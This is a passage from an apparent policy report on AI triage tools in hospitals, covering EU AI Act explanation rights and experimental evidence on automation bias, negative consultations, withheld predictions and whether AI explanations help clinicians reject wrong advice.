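Article 13 of the AI Act requires the supplier to give the organisation instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that may create risks. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output. These articles mostly call for explanations of the tool as a whole, and they do not give a nurse a personal right to see the reasons for each recommendation. In 2026 the European Union weakened Article 4, which covers staff knowledge of AI more generally. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding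 of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision their own right to an explanation. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out that the Commission's first proposal did not include it. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then require the organisation, not the nurse or the supplier, to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

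Patients may not be able to use this right yet. Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed those rules, though not the Article itself. The exemption for older systems may also exclude many of the models now in use. Until Article 26 requires organisations to tell people that they use such a system in decisions about them, a patient who waited because a model failed to flag him may not know he has anything to ask about.

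An explanation that helps a nurse may be of little use to the patient. A nurse who reads "No medical history on file" knows to ask about past illnesses. The patient would need to hear that software proposed level 4, that the nurse could have changed it, and why she did not. In a 2025 ruling on another credit score, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU Court of Justice held that handing over a formula does not sufficiently explain an automated decision. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

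A hospital can give the patient an honest account of a triage decision only if it recorded the reasons at the time. If it recorded the triage level the model proposed but not what else the nurse saw or why she agreed, it may have to generate reasons from the model months later. Those reasons might describe the model's calculation correctly but have played no part in the nurse's decision.

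## How often people follow wrong advice, and what changes it

A hospital that blames a nurse for accepting a wrong triage level assumes that a careful nurse would have rejected it. Green's case against human oversight depends on the assumption that even a careful nurse would usually accept it. Researchers can test these assumptions by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The results vary widely, partly because the studies count different things.

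### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

The early experiments used flight simulators. In Skitka's experiment, 80 students watched gauges and a map while they steered with a joystick. Half of them had an automated aid that showed which button to press and when, but it gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same gauges and faced the same events, so the aid must have made the difference.

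On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

The students underestimated the aid but relied on it anyway. They guessed that it gave correct instructions about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring tended to make more errors of both kinds.

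*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, concludes that both experts and novices stop monitoring automation properly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. A triage nurse who is repeatedly interrupted by colleagues works under similar conditions.

### Telling automation bias from an ordinary mistake

Following wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some of those clinicians might have misread the heart tracing without the computer, so the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the computer caused.

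One solution is to record each person's judgement before they see the advice. Researchers then count negative consultations, in which a person changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. In a positive consultation, correct advice leads the person to correct a wrong first judgement.

Suppose a model proposes triage levels for 500 patients and gets 100 of them wrong. Nurses first judge those 100 patients without the model and get 60 right. After seeing the model's proposals, they switch to the wrong level for 15 of those 60 and stay wrong about the other 40.

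| What a study might report | Rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong final levels, out of the model's 100 mistakes | 55% |
| Negative consultations, out of the 60 correct first judgements | 25% |
| Negative consultations, out of the model's 100 mistakes | 15% |
| Negative consultations, out of all 500 patients | 3% |

The nurses behaved in exactly the same way in every row. The 55 per cent figure greatly exaggerates the harm from the advice, since 40 of those 55 mistakes were the nurses' own. The 3 per cent figure measures how many patients the advice harmed, but it understates how easily the nurses were misled, because they gave up a quarter of the correct judgements they could have lost.

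A 2012 review of clinical decision-support software by Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", cases in which a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the software's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the studies in that review found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. By that estimate, clinicians who would misjudge 20 of 100 cases working alone would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. These studies mostly tested older software on decisions such as whether to prescribe a drug, so their figures are a historical benchmark rather than an estimate for current triage models.

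A sensible policy can still produce negative consultations, in which a nurse gives up a correct judgement for the model's wrong one. Suppose there are only two triage levels, a nurse alone chooses correctly for 70 per cent of patients, the model does so for 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 patients in 100, and the model will be right about 27 of them. A nurse who always deferred to the model would correct 27 of her own mistakes and lose 7 correct judgements. Her accuracy would rise by 20 points, but a researcher who counted only the 7 would call her biased.

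A study demonstrates bias in the full sense only if it shows that the person had evidence against the advice and gave it too little weight. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms. In weak automation bias, the user doesn't consult contrary evidence that is readily available, as when a nurse never looks up at a patient who is struggling to breathe. In strong automation bias, the user knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. A prompt to look at the patient could help with the weak form, but it is less likely to help with the strong form because the nurse has already seen the patient struggling.

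Counting negative consultations also leaves out most omission errors. If a nurse never examines an unflagged patient, she has made no first judgement for the tool to change. Researchers can measure those errors only by giving the same cases to people who work without the tool, as Skitka did.

### Pathologists at a 25 per cent threshold

Rosbach and colleagues used the before-and-after method with 28 pathology staff, 15 of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under a 10-second countdown.

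A common genetic test needs tissue with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below that threshold. Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 were negative consultations, a rate of about 7 per cent. This is the type of rate in the last row of the table above, because the 560 include images on which the AI was right and images that the participant had already misjudged alone. When participants had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they therefore switched to a wrong answer more than 7 per cent of the time.

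The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But at the 25 per cent line, the AI's advice led to 29 positive consultations and 38 negative ones. Moving an estimate from 80 to 65 when the truth is 60 makes it much more accurate but changes no decision, while moving one from 22 to 28 when the truth is 20 crosses the line and leads to the wrong decision. A triage model also turns a continuous risk into a few levels, so a hospital should check how the model affects the levels nurses assign as well as their estimates of risk.

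Some of the 38 may be unrelated to the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and one who estimates 24 per cent one day may estimate 27 two weeks later. Nobody in the experiment repeated the task without advice, so the researchers could not subtract such changes.

They also measured anchoring, the pull that a piece of information exerts on a later judgement. The weight a person gives to advice is

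weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The researchers fitted a similar formula to all 560 estimates and found that participants gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. If we ignore the formula's constant, a pathologist who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw the AI's estimate of 60 would settle on about 37, which is still on the wrong side of the cutoff even though she rejected most of the AI's error.

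A weight near one half can be reasonable, because averaging two advisers' estimates works well when the advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors. More worryingly, participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though by less.

Time pressure raised the weight people gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it, but the estimates in those cases missed the truth by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. With so few cases, that difference may be due to chance. The countdown is also a rough substitute for a waiting room, where a nurse hurries because other patients need her.

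### Physicians who watched their patients recover

Experience at work might teach staff which recommendations to doubt. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could discover from their patients' outcomes that an AI was wrong. In two online experiments, 223 people who said they worked as doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

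The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. On a scale where the correct answer was 50, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for patients labelled "high" and 51 for those labelled "low". They gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "high" patients and 56 per cent of the "low" patients.

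These choices affected the evidence physicians saw. An average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones, so about 19 "high" patients and 14 "low" ones would recover. The labels seemed to predict recovery because physicians had acted on them. To detect this, a physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but only about three of her "high" patients were untreated. Hospitals that test only the patients they already suspect of having a disease face the same problem, known as selective labels.

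That excuse applies less well to the 118 physicians in the second experiment. The drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it, whether they were labelled "high" or "low". The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, enough to see that they recovered just as often without the drug. The correct rating was 0 for both groups, but physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones, so they wrongly believed both that it worked and that it worked better for "high" patients.

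Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be purely a failure of reasoning. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing about the disease that could have led them to question the AI. They also had not been told whether the AI had passed any tests. But the researchers argue that even a physician who sensibly followed the labels should have noticed the recovery rates when rating the drug.

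The experiments also can't show how much of the effect came from the word "AI", because no group saw the same labels attributed to another source. An earlier study by the same researchers found a similar pattern among members of the public. In the first new experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how far they followed the labels.

This result gives less reason to expect that triage staff will discover a model's mistakes by using it. The physicians saw every outcome within seconds, but triage nurses often never learn what happened to their patients.

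### Experts doing realistic work

Testing people on an imaginary disease may overstate how often they follow wrong advice, since real experts have knowledge that helps them resist it. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suggest in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people who know a field well can often decide from the raw data and depend less on the reasons given for a particular recommendation. But some of the studies they gathered found automation bias and others found little or none. Studies of experts disagreed even when every tool proposed one answer for the user to accept or reject.

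Ziadeh and Knoche selected 37 studies and attribute the contradictions to poorly described tasks, tasks without a realistic setting and too little testing with the intended users. These faults also mean the survey only weakly supports the claim that realistic work protects experts. Studies with experts tend to use different tasks from studies with students, so comparing them can't show whether the task or the people made the difference.

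Wrong advice misled experts in two studies that used real medical cases. One is the pathology experiment. In the other, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 US hospital clinicians used the records of patients with acute respiratory failure to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. On conditions that an AI model tended to get wrong, they chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without the model and 50 per cent when they saw its predictions.

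In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms and told them that the suggestions came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. This 60-point gap is far larger than the effect Jabbour and colleagues found, but it combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. Dratsch and colleagues also made the first ten suggestions correct to build the readers' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

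Experience seems to give some protection against wrong advice. The most experienced radiologists still rated 45.5 per cent of mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, and more experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight. In the respiratory study, wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference statistically. If a hospital puts its newest nurses at the triage desk, they will probably follow more of the model's mistakes than experienced nurses would.

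More accurate models reduce harm, but staff tend to catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people are more likely to follow a tool's wrong advice when the tool is highly accurate. Suppose a hospital replaces a model that gets the triage level wrong for 10 patients in 100 with one that gets it wrong for 5, and the share of wrong levels that nurses accept rises from 40% to 60%. Accepted mistakes fall from 4 to 3 per 100 patients, so the new model is worth having, but nurses correct only 2 mistakes instead of 6.

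### Asking staff to judge first

A hospital could hide the model's recommendation until the nurse has entered her own. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, a study in which physicians tried a decision-support system, a large proportion preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it.

This order should help most against weak automation bias, because the nurse has to examine the patient before she has an answer to copy. It may help less once she sees the recommendation. In the respiratory study, clinicians read each patient's record before the predictions appeared, and wrong predictions still misled them. However, they did not have to commit to an answer first, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether doing so would have made them less likely to be misled.

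Commitment to their own judgement may also make staff reject good advice. The pathologists switched to the AI's side of the 25 per cent line in only 67 of 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept contrary suggestions, whether right or wrong. If the model is more accurate than the nurse, a rule that makes her more attached to her own judgement could harm patients.

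Having nurses choose a triage level before they see the recommendation would add little delay with tools like TriageGO, because they have already examined the patient and entered the vital signs by the time it appears. If each choice took 5 seconds, 100 patients would add about 8 minutes. The hospital would also have a record of the nurses' first judgements, which it could use to count positive and negative consultations among its own staff. With a tool that only flags cases, staff would have to examine every patient to make a first judgement, and the hospital probably bought the tool because they can't do that.

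### Reminders, pauses and training

A simpler idea is to remind people to check. Skitka tested this in a second study, in which 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid, but this did not reduce errors of either kind. Telling students beforehand that they must check every instruction also had no significant effect, and neither did adding a second person to help with the monitoring.

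Only one form of training reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Skitka told some students that people tend to rely too heavily on automated aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training. But they missed just as many events the aid didn't announce as the others did. Explaining automation bias to nurses may therefore help them question a flag without making them more likely to notice an unflagged patient.

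A forced pause, such as locking the "accept" button for 10 seconds, goes further than a reminder. Skitka's study did not test this, and a pause alone may not be enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who looked at information showing that the tool was wrong and still followed its advice, which researchers call looking but not seeing. A nurse could likewise spend the pause looking at a pulse of 140 while thinking about the next patient.

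A ten-second pause for each of 100 patients adds nearly 17 minutes of delay, most of it on recommendations that were right. A hospital could limit the pause to cases where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as when the model assigns a low urgency level to a patient with chest pain. Five such cases would add only 50 seconds, but the hospital would have to know in advance where the model is likely to make dangerous mistakes.

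A second nurse costs far more, and Skitka's result suggests that simply adding one may achieve little. Both students in each pair saw the same screen and the same wrong instruction, and one of them had arithmetic problems to do. A second nurse who assessed the patient without seeing the model's triage level might do better, but the hospital would then need two assessments for every patient.

### Holding people accountable, and for what

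If people check less when they think the machine is responsible, making them accountable might restore their attention. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people in a simulated cockpit who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance showed significantly less automation bias.

The result was weaker in professional pilots. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable as part of an experiment, but this did not significantly change their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel so accountable that the experiment added little. When the researchers later grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt more accountable did better. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, though, so this doesn't show that an employer could improve performance by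 telling staff they are responsible.

Whether people follow wrong advice probably depends on what they are accountable for. Burdick and colleagues' result concerns accountability for accuracy and performance, but emergency departments also judge nurses by how long patients wait. A nurse who must explain every delay has a reason to accept the proposed triage level and move on.

Holding staff accountable for accuracy is difficult in triage because good decisions often turn out badly. If 40 per cent of flagged patients deteriorate, a nurse may reason well in judging one of them safe to wait, and that patient may still deteriorate. A manager who reviews only bad outcomes would punish her for bad luck and overlook a colleague who never examined a patient but whose patient happened to recover.

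Accountability for the process avoids this because the reviewer asks how the nurse reached her decision. The reviewer might ask whether she counted the patient's breaths and whether anything she saw contradicted the model. This is better suited to reducing automation bias than a review of outcomes, because people with the bias neglect evidence. But neither cockpit study shows how well it would work at a triage desk. Staff may also learn to write convincing reasons for decisions they made without thinking.

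The time needed depends on which decisions nurses must justify. If a nurse spent 20 seconds writing a reason for every patient, 100 patients would take her 33 minutes. Asking for reasons only when she overrides the model would save most of that time, but it would make following the model easier than overriding it, which the hospital wants to discourage. A supervisor could instead discuss a few randomly chosen decisions at the end of each shift, including some in which the nurse followed the model. These discussions would take staff time but wouldn't hold up the queue.

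### When the model withholds a recommendation

In selective prediction, software hides the outputs most likely to mislead, so that users can't follow them, and asks users to decide alone. Developers often assume that users will then perform as well as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in their respiratory study.

Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see only some. When the software withheld a prediction from the second group, it displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood this to mean they were getting no prediction and should make their own assessment.

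The table shows the results for conditions where the model was wrong or the software judged its prediction potentially harmful.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw wrong predictions. They would miss a needed treatment in 42 of 100 cases, compared with 31 when no AI was involved. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in these patients.

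Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the model had found nothing. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the remaining predictions drew attention away from the condition whose prediction was withheld. If the software predicted that heart failure was likely and withheld its prediction for pneumonia, a clinician might treat the heart failure and think less about pneumonia. Under either explanation, the missed treatments would be a kind of omission error.

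Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The second group may have learned from experience what an abstention means. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups. A hospital could teach staff to treat an abstention as a reason to examine the case more closely, then use practice cases to check whether they do.

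Withholding a recommendation is harder in a queue, because the patient still needs a place in it. Putting the patient at the back has the same effect as a low score, and putting them at the front delays everyone else, as a false alarm would. The safest choice may be for a nurse to assess the patient fully and decide where they go. If the model withheld a recommendation for 20 patients in 100 and each needed 2 extra minutes, this would add 40 minutes of nursing time.

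Real software would also be worse at selecting which predictions to hide. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and also hid a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. A triage model has to estimate its own uncertainty before anyone knows the outcome, so it will sometimes be confident in a wrong triage level and show it. If the hospital sets the model to abstain more often to hide more of these errors, nurses will have to assess more patients without its help.

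## Whether explanations help staff reject wrong advice

A hospital whose nurses keep accepting wrong triage levels might show them the reasons for each level. Supporters of case-level explanations expect this to help nurses catch more mistakes, while critics expect it to make wrong levels as convincing as right ones. To test this, researchers have to show some people recommendations with reasons and others recommendations alone, include some wrong recommendations, and count separately how often people accept the right and wrong ones. Several studies of explanations skip one of these steps.

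### How average accuracy can mislead

Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups, urgent and not urgent, and is right 80 per cent of the time. Without reasons, nurses accept 95 per cent of its right recommendations and reject 30 per cent of its wrong ones. With reasons, they accept 98 per cent of the right ones and reject 20 per cent of the wrong ones. As there are only two groups, a nurse who rejects a wrong recommendation always ends up with the right answer. Her accuracy is therefore

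accuracy = 0.8 × (share of right advice accepted) + 0.2 × (share of wrong advice rejected)

| Per 1,000 patients | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 760 | 784 |
| Right advice rejected | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 140 | 160 |
| Correct decisions | 820 (82.0%) | 824 (82.4%) |

The nurses' accuracy rose slightly when they were given reasons, but only because they accepted more advice of both kinds, right and wrong, from a model that is usually right. They also became worse at telling right advice from wrong, which a researcher who reported only accuracy would miss. Without reasons, they accepted 95 per cent of right advice and 70 per cent of wrong advice, a gap of 25 points. With reasons, they accepted 98 per cent and 80 per cent, a gap of 18 points, and followed 20 more wrong recommendations.

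This model gives four right recommendations for every wrong one. If an explanation leads staff to accept one percentage point more of the right advice, their overall accuracy stays the same even if they reject four percentage points less of the wrong advice. For a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, one point offsets nineteen. The more accurate the model, the more easily an explanation that merely makes staff compliant will look like a success.

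Whether patients benefit depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, the reasons prevent 24 wrong rejections and cause 20 wrong acceptances, so patients are worse off overall if a wrong acceptance does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Accepting a wrong "not urgent" leaves a sick patient waiting, while accepting a wrong "urgent" mostly delays other people, so a hospital would want separate figures for the two.

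### The Vienna triage experiment

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems on rapid triage decisions* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gave explanations to physicians doing a task close to triage. The 32 physicians came from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of the Medical University of Vienna, and 21 were still in specialist training. Each had four hours to review the paper records of 59 real, critically ill patients and decide who should get a scarce intensive care bed.

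For each patient, the physician first estimated the chance of survival with intensive care. A computer then displayed its own estimate, and the physician gave a second one before choosing between intensive care and palliative care. The researchers told the physicians that there were two independent AI systems, but both displayed the same survival figure, which came from a formula based on an existing score for Covid-19 patients. One of them also displayed a graphic of the factors that had supposedly influenced the figure. The physician saw only one of the two systems for each patient, chosen at random.

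The researchers measured weight on advice, the same kind of measure that Rosbach and colleagues used with pathologists. A physician who first says 60 per cent, sees advice of 30 and settles on 50 has moved 10 of the 30 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.33. They limited the weight to between 0 and 1 and excluded cases where the first estimate equalled the advice.

The median weight physicians gave the advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it. If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.115). In 30 per cent of cases the physicians did not move toward the advice at all, and in the rest they typically moved halfway. Their median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last, but they gave the advice no more weight when they worked faster.

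The advice still influenced physicians, who typically moved their survival estimates 4 percentage points towards it. These estimates closely matched their decisions about beds. The researchers calculated that a patient had a 50 per cent chance of intensive care at an estimated survival of about 51 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance at about 71 per cent. If the estimate drives the decision, a 4-point rise from the 50 per cent mark would increase a patient's chance of a bed to about 64 per cent.

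In February 2023, eight to fourteen months after the sessions, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave the system with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the one without a median of 4 (p = 0.007).

However, the graphic mixed real factors with invented ones, and the researchers had generated all its values at random. No physician could have used it to recognise a bad estimate, so the experiment doesn't show what accurate reasons would do. The researchers also didn't measure whether the estimates were right. Even if they had, the average weight physicians gave to advice would not have shown whether they could tell good advice from bad. A physician who moved a third of the way towards every figure and one who fully accepted the best third of the figures and ignored the others would both have an average weight of 0.33.

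In the experiment, a display that only looked like an explanation did not make these physicians follow the advice noticeably more. This is weak evidence against critics who think any reasons will persuade, because some physicians questioned the factors in the graphic and might have found real reasons more convincing. Laxar and colleagues also designed the experiment to detect a difference of 0.2 in weight on advice, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

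### What people report and what they do

In Vienna, physicians remembered trusting one system more, but it did not influence them more. Trust ratings still had some value, because physicians who reported more trust in the software overall gave its advice more weight (a correlation of 0.56). But if a hospital had asked these physicians whether the graphic was worth having, they would have answered favourably even though it showed random numbers.

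In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an AI system gave reasons for its diagnoses in terms that dermatologists use. Compared with AI support that gave no reasons, this increased clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not make those diagnoses more accurate.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues separated trust, confidence and reliance more carefully. They asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to judge the age of a fetus by eye from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head, so nobody was practised at judging age this way. Each clinician judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation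 showed parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the new one, with the matching areas highlighted.

Seeing the model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Seeing its reasons as well reduced the error to 14.3, but this further drop may be due to chance or, because everyone saw the reasons last, to practice. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Their stated trust in the model did not rise, and the weight they gave its advice did not change significantly (0.65 without reasons and 0.71 with them).

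Nicolson and colleagues also tried to measure appropriate reliance directly. They counted a clinician as relying on the model if her second estimate was closer to the model's than her first was. They called this reliance appropriate if the model's estimate was more accurate than her first, and over-reliance if it was not. Clinicians relied on the model appropriately, or were right not to rely on it, for 65.8 per cent of images without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them. The difference was again not significant.

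This measure is better than average accuracy, but it has some oddities. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the clinician's first estimate is 27 weeks and the model's is 34. If she then settles on 30, she is right, but the measure counts this as over-reliance because the model's error was larger than hers. A clinician can also raise her score just by following the model more often, because the model is usually more accurate, with an average error of only 9.4 days when used alone.

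Individual clinicians' reactions varied widely around these averages. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four less accurate, and the changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97 to 69 per cent of images, and her average error grew by 4.4 days. She wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Explanations can therefore also cause algorithm aversion, leading people to reject advice that is better than their own judgement. Another clinician, who agreed with the model on every image in both rounds, said that proof of its accuracy was enough explanation.

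Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful afterwards tended to be those who had improved. But the study had only ten participants, and the finding conflicts with an earlier study by Nagendran and colleagues, cited by Nicolson and colleagues, in which clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with its influence on what they prescribed. The evidence for letting hospital staff choose whether to see explanations is therefore weak.

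Some research on explanations in triage measures only trust. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 263 people without medical training, recruited mostly through Reddit. Participants made choices in four triage scenarios, such as whether to treat an injured child or another casualty. They then read how an automated decision-maker had handled a similar case and rated how much they trusted it. One group saw the decision-maker's reasons, a second could open them with a button and a third saw none.

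Participants trusted the decision-maker more when it had made the same choice as they had, with 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating (p = 0.02). Among people who disagreed with the decision, giving no reasons reduced the odds to 0.64 times those in the group with the button, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Among people who agreed, it reduced the odds to about 0.90 times. The difference between these two effects was well within the range of chance, and it pointed in the opposite direction to Smith and colleagues' conclusion that explanations had most effect on people who already agreed with the decision.

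The scenarios were also designed to have no right answer, because the funders were interested in decisions on which experts differ. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasons help anyone reject wrong advice. It does show that people trusted a decision-maker that shared their opinion, as most of the Australian intensive care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues said they would. High trust may therefore be a poor sign, because a nurse who misjudges a patient will tend to trust a model that makes the same mistake, which is when she most needs a warning.

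### What happens when the model is wrong

In another trial, published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues used systematically biased models to test whether explanations expose mistakes. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. This is disappointing for supporters of explanations because a systematically biased model repeats the same kind of mistake, which clinicians should find easier to spot than an isolated one. The explanations may still have reduced the harm somewhat.

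Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation when an AI's advice was right and when it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the experiment described in the preprint, 623 members of the public judged from photographs whether each of 12 skin marks was a melanoma or a harmless mole. They saw an AI model's prediction for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten predictions were right and two were wrong.

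One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. A second also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, and a third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth read an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's judgements without the AI.

| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
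|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The results match the pattern of the invented nurses. The kinds of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect in both cases. Average accuracy was highest with written explanations, but the overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, written explanations did significantly more harm than showing confidence only (p = 0.035).

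Written explanations raised average accuracy only because the AI was right so often. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for a less accurate model, written explanations would lower average accuracy once the model was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement with the AI also came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for cancer. That is worthwhile, but mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is a worse error.

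Participants seemed to accept the written explanations regardless of their quality. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, participants did better with a poorly rated written explanation than with a poorly rated heat map or set of similar images. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy.

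The language model rarely described features that were not in the photograph. More often, it described ambiguous features as if they clearly fitted the diagnosis. When the AI wrongly labelled an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, the explanation described one half as not matching the other. Anyone who checked the photograph would have seen that this was true.

### Written reasons for turning a case away

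The same problem appeared when experienced people screened applications. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators make 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should go forward in a competition for projects with a social purpose. Some evaluators worked alone, some received a language model's recommendation, and some received the recommendation with written reasons. The researchers compared these decisions with the judgement of an independent expert panel.

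Evaluators who read the reasons followed the recommendations more often, especially recommendations to reject, some of which were wrong by the panel's standard. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as saying that the reasons had the effect of "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning rejections of proposals the panel would have advanced. Evaluators also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person overrules wrong advice. The researchers think evaluators relied on the text instead of doing their own checking.

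Accounts of the study differ on whether AI with written reasons was better than no AI. In the abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, people given AI recommendations, with or without reasons, outperformed those who worked alone. In the later paper that Wright quotes, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. In both versions, adding reasons to the recommendations made people more likely to follow them but did not improve their decisions.

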